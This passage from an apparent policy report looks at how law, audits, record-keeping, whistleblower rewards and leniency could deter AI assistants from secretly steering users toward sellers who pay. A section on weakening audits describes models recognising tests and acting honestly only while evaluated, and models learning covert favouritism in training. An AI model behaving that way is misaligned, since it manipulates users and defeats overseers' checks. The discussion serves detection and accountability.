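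States have moved faster, mostly to protect children and people who form emotional bonds with chatbots. Most state proposals rely on attorneys general, and a significant minority would also let users sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*. The law firm Baker Botts calls this risk "manageable" for companies that follow the required procedures, which suggests that such sums need not drive honest companies away. Washington State's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets users sue, and IAPP warns that the law's broad definitions could cover ordinary brand chatbots.

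New Jersey's A5607, which had passed one committee by mid-November, would go further by making companies strictly liable for injuries from any chatbot. A user could sue only for actual damages and legal costs, so someone who lost $60 would recover $60 plus those costs, although the state could seek $5,000 per violation. The bill follows a model, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), that does not define "injury", so it is unclear whether overpaying counts. The model bill also forbids using a conversation to choose which product to advertise. Because it defines an advertisement as any paid promotion, it seems to ban paid recommendations within a chat even if the company labels them.

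In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and displace state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). An earlier draft might leave general state consumer law in place, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). For hidden steering, keeping that general law probably matters more than keeping the new chatbot laws.

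The best-known court ruling is *Garcia v. Character.AI* (2025), a case over a teenager's death. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the judge let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. The ruling makes it easier to treat chatbots as products, but it barely addresses users who lost only money.

### A duty of loyalty

A financial adviser who takes a secret commission can break the law even if the client loses nothing. In 1963, the US Supreme Court held that an investment adviser had to disclose that he was buying shares shortly before recommending them, and that regulators did not have to prove he intended or caused harm. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) says AI assistants currently have no such duty and proposes that they disclose conflicts of interest, eliminate them or refuse the task. Senator Mark Warner wants AI agents to operate like fiduciaries,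 who must put another's interests before their own (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*).

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers already owe this duty to long-term users of an assistant, because those users come to rely on it, can't check whose interests it serves, and are using something the developer designed to appear to be on their side. Lange compares a developer with a conflict of interest to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she profits from. The trustee has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgment made under such a conflict.

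The main advantage of using lawsuits against hidden steering is that nobody has to work out what an honest assistant would have said. The user shows that the company's own revenue influenced the answers. The usual remedy is disgorgement, which makes the company give up its profits from the steering and is a weak deterrent by itself.

Lange also thinks a conflict of interest is harder to control in an AI company than in an adviser's office. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but training can build the company's revenue into the model's judgment. Lange concludes that a company that can't separate the two must stop the conflicted activity. In the case of hidden steering, the company would have to stop training the model on sales.

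A duty of loyalty could extend too far. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticises an example that OpenAI's guidance for its models marks as acceptable, in which a shop's assistant answers a question about a competitor by turning to the shop's own products. Most customers would expect this from a shop, so the duty makes more sense for assistants that present themselves as independent.

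A more general objection is that a strict duty could take away a free service from users and customers from advertisers. But hidden steering is a poor way to pay for that service. In the running example, each user loses $60 so that the company can gain $40, so the user would be better off paying the $40 openly. The company may not need the secrecy either, since labelled persuasion outsold concealed persuasion in the ebook experiment. However, that result also suggests the duty would be weak if disclosure were enough to satisfy it, because a company could label its recommendations and go on persuading users.

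### Making executives pay

Polinsky and Shavell point out that damages against a company, like fines, often don't penalize the employees at fault. Three rules from finance apply directly to the people in charge: clawback of pay, certification of compliance, and bans from office.

Clawback alone has the same flaw as disgorgement. A manager who earns a $2 million bonus from steering and has a 20 per cent chance of losing it still expects to keep $1.6 million. Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to recover executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts, even if the executives did nothing improper. That rule would not cover steering, because the revenue from it is real and the accounts are correct. A ban can cost a manager far more. A 20 per cent chance of losing $10 million in future pay offsets the bonus, and the manager can't diversify that risk as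 a shareholder can.

The American bank Wells Fargo shows how slowly such penalties can reach senior executives. Its leaders set aggressive sales targets, and employees responded by opening perhaps 3.5 million accounts that customers had not asked for. The leaders did not have to order this, just as an AI company does not have to tell a model to favour certain sellers if its training rewards doing so. By September 2016 the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people, most of them junior, before any senior executive lost pay. Its board later took back or cancelled about $69 million of pay for the former chief executive, John Stumpf. In 2020 a federal regulator fined Stumpf $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life.

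Certification can also leave subordinates with the blame. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts, and wilfully giving a false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under this law. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to accounting fraud, but Scrushy blamed them, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof was lower, ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. An AI executive could also claim not to know what the training score contained. This excuse would be weaker if the executive had to certify that the company had tested its model for favouritism, because an investigator can check whether the tests took place.

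Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each major area of their business. The regulator can punish that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a violation, even if the manager never ordered it. An AI company could similarly name someone responsible for commercial influence on its model. The company might choose someone too junior to resist the sales department, so the law would have to require someone with the power to change the model's training.

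Florida's attorney general has named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company in a lawsuit over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects others who sue chatbot companies to use the case as a model. If they also name executives, managers who approve training a chatbot on a score based on sales may consider the risk to their own money as well as the company's.

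## Would audits, records and whistleblowers raise the chance of being caught?

If a company makes $1 billion from manipulation, the fine needed to cancel its expected profit is $5 billion when it has a 20 per cent chance of paying, but only about $1.7 billion when the chance is 60 per cent. UK consumer law already allows a fine of up to $2 billion for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which is enough to deter at 60 per cent but far too little at 20 per cent. Better detection could therefore deter companies without the much higher fines that would otherwise be needed.

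In the worked example, the 20 per cent overall chance of punishment came from a one-in-three chance of detection and a 60 per cent chance of punishment once detected. Both would have to improve. Suppose audits find half of the schemes that now go unnoticed, and rewards for whistleblowers expose a quarter of the rest. Only a quarter of all schemes would then stay hidden (⅔ × ½ × ¾). If good records also raise the chance of punishment after detection to 80 per cent, the overall chance is 75 per cent × 80 per cent, or 60 per cent. These inputs are guesses, and the real effects would overlap, because a scheme hidden well enough to escape an audit is probably hidden from most of the staff too.

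When a model has learned favouritism in training, an audit that raises suspicion does little to increase the chance of a sanction unless it also produces evidence that an authority can use. The pessimistic estimate for that case was a 1.6 per cent chance of sanction. If audits raised the chance of a credible suspicion from 23 to 80 per cent and the later steps stayed the same, the overall chance would be only 5.8 per cent (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6), and the break-even penalty would be about $17.4 billion.

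### What an auditor would examine

An auditor would start with the instructions the model receives, including the system prompt. The auditor would also need to examine any other software that may choose which products the model sees, because a rule there that drops a cheaper hotel leaves no trace in the prompt. The auditor needs every version of these instructions and rules from the period under review, including those for particular countries or groups of users.

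The auditor would next examine the scores that the company used in training. A score that counts purchases through paid links is an obvious problem. A score for "completed tasks" can have the same effect if it counts a purchase as a success and a user's decision to keep an old laptop as a failure. The auditor could ask the company to train a small model twice, with and without the suspect score, and compare the results. That wouldn't prove what happened in the full-sized model, but it would cost far less than retraining it.

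Contracts with sellers show who pays, how much, and whether the company promised anything in return. The auditor should also read the related emails. Practice Fusion's contract stated that its alert would not promote the sponsor's drugs, but elsewhere the company's staff discussed the expected sales.

The auditor can then compare revenue with recommendations to see whether hotels that pay more appear more often than others with similar prices and ratings. A link isn't conclusive, since a good hotel may be able to afford a higher commission. Sudden changes are more informative. If a chain raises its commission from 10 to 15 per cent in March and its share of recommendations jumps within a week, while its prices and ratings stay the same, quality is unlikely to explain the jump.

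### A paired test with 1,000 questions

The strongest evidence would come from asking the assistant the same question twice and changing only the company's commercial interest. For the second run, the auditor would delete any line in the system prompt that favours a partner, and set every commission to zero if the ranking software receives commission data. The user's history, the available hotels and the model version would stay the same.

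Suppose the auditor asks 1,000 questions about hotels and records whether the partner's hotel comes first.

| | Partner first without the commission | Partner not first without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner first with the commission | 140 | 110 | 250 |
| Partner not first with it | 60 | 690 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Across 1,000 cases, the partner comes first 250 times with the commission and 200 times without it, a bias of five percentage points. In 830 cases the result is the same both times. If the commission made no difference, the other 170 should split about 85 to 85. They split 110 to 60, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

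The number of questions needed depends on the size of the bias, b, and on the share of pairs with different results, d. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs is approximately:

(1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − b²))² ÷ b²

For a five-point bias, b is 0.05.

| Share of pairs with different results | Pairs needed to find a five-point bias |
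|---|---|
| 8% (very consistent answers) | 250 |
| 17% (the example above) | 530 |
| 35% (the two answers are unrelated) | 1,100 |

In the example, 530 pairs of answers, or 1,060 answers, are enough. An outsider who compares two separate samples needs about 1,100 answers of each kind, or about 2,200 in total.

Knowing which users to test reduces the number of answers needed by far more. In the earlier example of steering aimed at the wealthiest 5 per cent of users, an outsider needed about 25,600 answers of each kind. An auditor who has read the targeting rule can test only those users and needs about 80 of each kind.

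If a model learned its preference in training, there is no instruction to delete. The auditor can instead give the model descriptions of two hotels and then swap the names. If the model picks the same name with either description, it is biased toward that name. Fame could explain the bias, so the auditor should repeat the test with equally famous chains that pay nothing. If a paying chain gains 12 points from its name and the non-paying chains gain 7, the unexplained bias is 5 points.

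Counting how often a sponsored product is listed first would miss some steering. In the ebook experiment, the models also wrote more about sponsored books and described the others blandly. An auditor would therefore have to compare the descriptions, or show both answers to volunteers and record what they choose.

### What outsiders can establish on their own

Salvi and colleagues point out that these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. A consumer organisation can show that a chain's share of recommendations has jumped, or that accounts that appear wealthy get more expensive suggestions, but usually not that anyone paid for this.

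An outside organisation could test whether commissions affect an assistant's recommendations without seeing any internal documents. It could recruit 40 small hotels, choose 20 at random to join the assistant's commission programme, and compare how often the assistant recommends each group. Random selection would tend to even out differences in quality between the groups, so with enough hotels and questions, the test could show that commissions affect recommendations. It would work only for programmes that any seller can join, so it would miss a secret agreement with one large chain.

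### Do auditors tell the truth?

An audit raises the chance of sanction only if the auditor reports what it finds. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. They falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit.

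Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state's regulator at 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
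- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Those who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

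The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to be known as lenient even with rechecks. Plants and auditors could still agree on side payments if fees were raised without rechecks.

An AI company should not choose its auditor or set the auditor's pay. Facebook did both under its 2012 order, although the FTC had to approve its choice. An authority could instead collect a levy from AI companies and assign auditors itself. A levy of 0.05 per cent of turnover would raise $10 million a year from the invented company, whose hidden steering costs users $1.5 billion. That would pay for a team of about 15 people at $500,000 each and leave $2.5 million for computing and rechecks.

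Some of this would be harder for AI models than it was for pollution in Gujarat. Dozens of firms there could measure pollution, but only a few organisations can examine a leading AI model, and some of them may want other work from its developer. A college could repeat a pollution reading about ten days later, but a company may have changed its model by then, so a second auditor would need a saved copy of the version the first one tested. The law also set a numerical limit on what plants could emit, but no law sets a permitted amount of bias.

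### Audits and data access in the European Union

The Digital Services Act already requires yearly outside audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million such users, but the requirement applies only after the European Commission designates a service. Google Search was designated in 2023, so the requirement probably covers its AI summaries too.

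The company chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. The law adds some protection, since the auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The audit covers compliance with the Digital Services Act, including labelling advertisements and explaining the main factors in recommendations, but it isn't specifically required to include a paired test of whether payments influence an answer.

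The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act appeared in late 2024, and several identified breaches. The Commission issued the first fine under the act in December 2025, €120 million against the social network X. That case began in December 2023, before any of the audit reports, so the audits can't have started it. So far, they provide little evidence that auditing raises the chance of a sanction.

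The act also gives researchers a right to request public data from the largest services, and since October 2025 approved researchers can apply for internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The act's list of these risks includes harm to consumer protection, so a study of hidden steering might qualify. Companies can ask for a request to be changed if it would expose trade secrets. Part of X's fine was for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made such access too difficult. Companies that resist sharing public data will probably resist sharing data on their commissions even more.

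### The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

American AI companies have recently gone further than the law requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The evaluators' work concerns safety, and none of the announced projects covers sales or commissions.

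The arrangements still show what access an outsider can get. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week Transluce project on tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can read many transcripts from training and testing, as well as the model's unedited reasoning. This material would also help find learned favouritism. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

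Critics consider the programme too narrow. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An auditor looking for hidden steering would especially need those messages, because a sales manager is unlikely to record the purpose of a ranking change in an official document.

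A review of this kind can be small. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and held about fifteen interviews. This took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year's work for one person. An audit of every product category, country and user group would take more work.

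It is still unsettled who should pay evaluators. Anthropic wrote in its post on evaluators that they should not depend on the company financially. METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it access and computing credits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture may be as honest as METR, but it has more to lose from a damaging report because it has a large stake in the partnership. Funding both from a common pool would reduce their conflicts of interest.

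### Which records a company should keep

An audit can't reconstruct a prompt the company has deleted. A law against hidden steering could require companies to keep every version of their system prompts, the scores used in training, contracts with sellers and a copy of each released model. For a sample of answers, they could also keep a list of the products the assistant considered, with each one's price and commission. Trivago's records of passed-over offers let the court estimate the company's extra revenue.

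Storing a billion product lists at two kilobytes each would take two terabytes, which costs perhaps $500 a year at ordinary cloud prices. Copies of models and full conversations take more space, and conversations raise the more serious problem of privacy. A company could reduce the privacy risk by removing names and keeping only the facts that affected the ranking, such as a user's country or spending group.

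Failure to keep records is also much easier to prove than deception. Since 2021, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms whose staff discussed business on private messaging apps without preserving the messages. The SEC didn't need to show that the messages concealed fraud. For an AI company, the penalty for missing records would have to be close to the penalty for manipulation, or it would be cheaper to delete the evidence.

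### How a company could weaken an audit

A company might make its assistant behave honestly whenever it is being audited, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to cut their emissions during laboratory tests. The model could also do this without being instructed to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the reasons why tests of a finished model are not enough. Auditors can respond by replaying real users' questions and comparing the answers with those the users received. If the partner's hotel comes first in 25 per cent of the original answers but 20 per cent of the replayed ones, under what should be the same settings, the auditors have reason to ask the company for an explanation.

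Audits can also become a formality, as PwC's favourable reports on Facebook's privacy controls suggest. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to confirm or disprove specific claims by the developer and publish the results. The proposal concerns safety, but the approach also suits commercial steering well, because OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers is one such claim. A paired test can produce evidence against that promise even if committees have approved the ranking system.

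Companies will object that audits expose trade secrets, and this concern can limit what auditors publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give a parliamentary committee the full report and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers advance faster.

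That reason is weaker for an audit of recommendations. A finding that a partner's hotel comes first in 25 per cent of answers with a commission and 20 per cent without it reveals nothing about how to build a better model. The commission rates are confidential, but an authority could receive them without publishing them. Evaluators also have ways to protect secrets. One evaluator's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which uses code names for unreleased models. A law would need to guarantee that the authority gets the unredacted report, since a finding that stays inside the company doesn't raise the chance of sanction.

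Checking every company would risk punishing more honest ones by mistake. In the worked example, an authority wrongly punished a tenth of the honest companies it investigated. If audits led it to investigate all honest companies with the same error rate, each would face a 10 per cent chance of punishment, compared with 60 per cent for a dishonest company. Only the 50-point difference would deter manipulation, so the break-even penalty would rise from $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Honest companies might also stop recommending products to avoid being wrongly punished.

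Paired tests should produce fewer such errors than a simple count of recommendations, because a famous brand is equally famous in both runs. Stricter thresholds also reduce false alarms. An auditor who checks 200 sellers with a 5 per cent risk of error for each can expect about ten false alarms. Reducing that risk to 0.025 per cent per seller lowers the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit to about 5 per cent, but raises the number of pairs needed for each seller from 530 to about 1,400. At one cent per answer, testing all 200 sellers separately would still cost less than $6,000.

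### What employees can expose

Employees often find frauds that auditors miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) studied frauds discovered at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19 per cent of them, industry regulators 16 per cent, the media and auditors 14 per cent each, and the SEC only 6 per cent. As with cartels, these figures cover only discovered frauds, so they don't show what share of all frauds employees would report.

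Money appears to matter. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers. In the version of the study published in 2010, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and such rewards are often available, and 14 per cent in other industries. The 2007 version found no increase in frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, but research by Heemin Lee on similar state laws also suggests that they can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*

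The SEC has had its own reward programme since 2010. It pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people, which implies that authorities collected at least $7 billion in the cases concerned. Nobody knows how much of this they would have collected without the tips. Sorting the tips is also a burden. The SEC received almost 25,000 in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

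An AI employee who reports hidden steering to the FTC can't expect such a reward, because the agency has no programme for it. The SEC's programme applies only if the company also broke securities law, for example by misleading investors about where its revenue came from. If Congress extended the same percentages to hidden steering, a penalty of $1.7 billion would bring an award of at least $170 million. Because large awards might tempt someone to wait while the violation grows, the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

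When many employees know about a scheme, even a small increase in their willingness to report it would matter. In the earlier example of 100 employees, raising each one's yearly chance of reporting from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent raises the chance of at least one report from 18 to 39 per cent. If only five employees knew, that chance would still be below 3 per cent. If a model has learned to favour sellers who pay and nobody has noticed, a reward for reporting has no effect unless it leads someone to look for the problem.

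### The risk of speaking up

In the 2010 version of the fraud study, 82 per cent of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said they were fired, left under pressure or lost responsibilities. AI employees may also stand to lose valuable company shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

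An OpenAI safety executive reportedly lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and employees who see such a dispute may decide to keep quiet.

Most of the debate about protecting AI whistleblowers concerns dangers that aren't yet illegal, which ordinary whistleblower laws tend not to cover. That gap matters less for hidden steering, because deceiving consumers is already illegal. California protects employees who report a suspected breach of state or federal law, and an EU directive protects those who report breaches of consumer law. But an engineer who sees only a training score may not realise that the training has produced anything unlawful.

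The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would add federal protection for people who report violations of federal law in developing or using AI. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, and an employer couldn't use an arbitration clause to block the claim. The bill would make reporting less risky, but it offers no rewards for doing it. Broader Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

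### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Reducing the penalty for companies that report themselves can make them less afraid to test their own models. Suppose a company discovers that its model has learned to favour sellers who pay the company, and that this has earned $1 billion. If the company keeps quiet, it has a 20 per cent chance of paying $5 billion, or $1 billion on average. It has a financial reason to report only if reporting would cost less than that.

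A higher chance of being caught can make reporting cheaper than staying silent. At 60 per cent, a company that stays silent would pay $3 billion on average. An authority could then charge a company that came forward $1.2 billion, slightly more than its whole profit, and the company would still save an average of $1.8 billion by reporting. The discount should end once an investigation or audit begins. Otherwise, a company could steer its users for years and confess only when it was about to be caught.

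Leniency works best when several parties share a secret. Under American cartel policy, the first member to confess can escape criminal punishment, so each has a reason to confess before the others. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the version introduced in 1993 raised the cartel detection rate by 62 per cent and lowered the rate of new cartels forming by 59 per cent. He reached these figures by fitting a model to discovered cartels, so they depend on the model's assumptions.

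An AI company that secretly sells places in its recommendations can be exposed by the buyers, a risk it doesn't face when it favours its own products. A hotel chain that paid to be recommended first, for example, has the contract, the invoices and perhaps emails about what it was buying. If buyers could avoid their own penalties by confessing, each new buyer would increase the AI company's risk of being caught.
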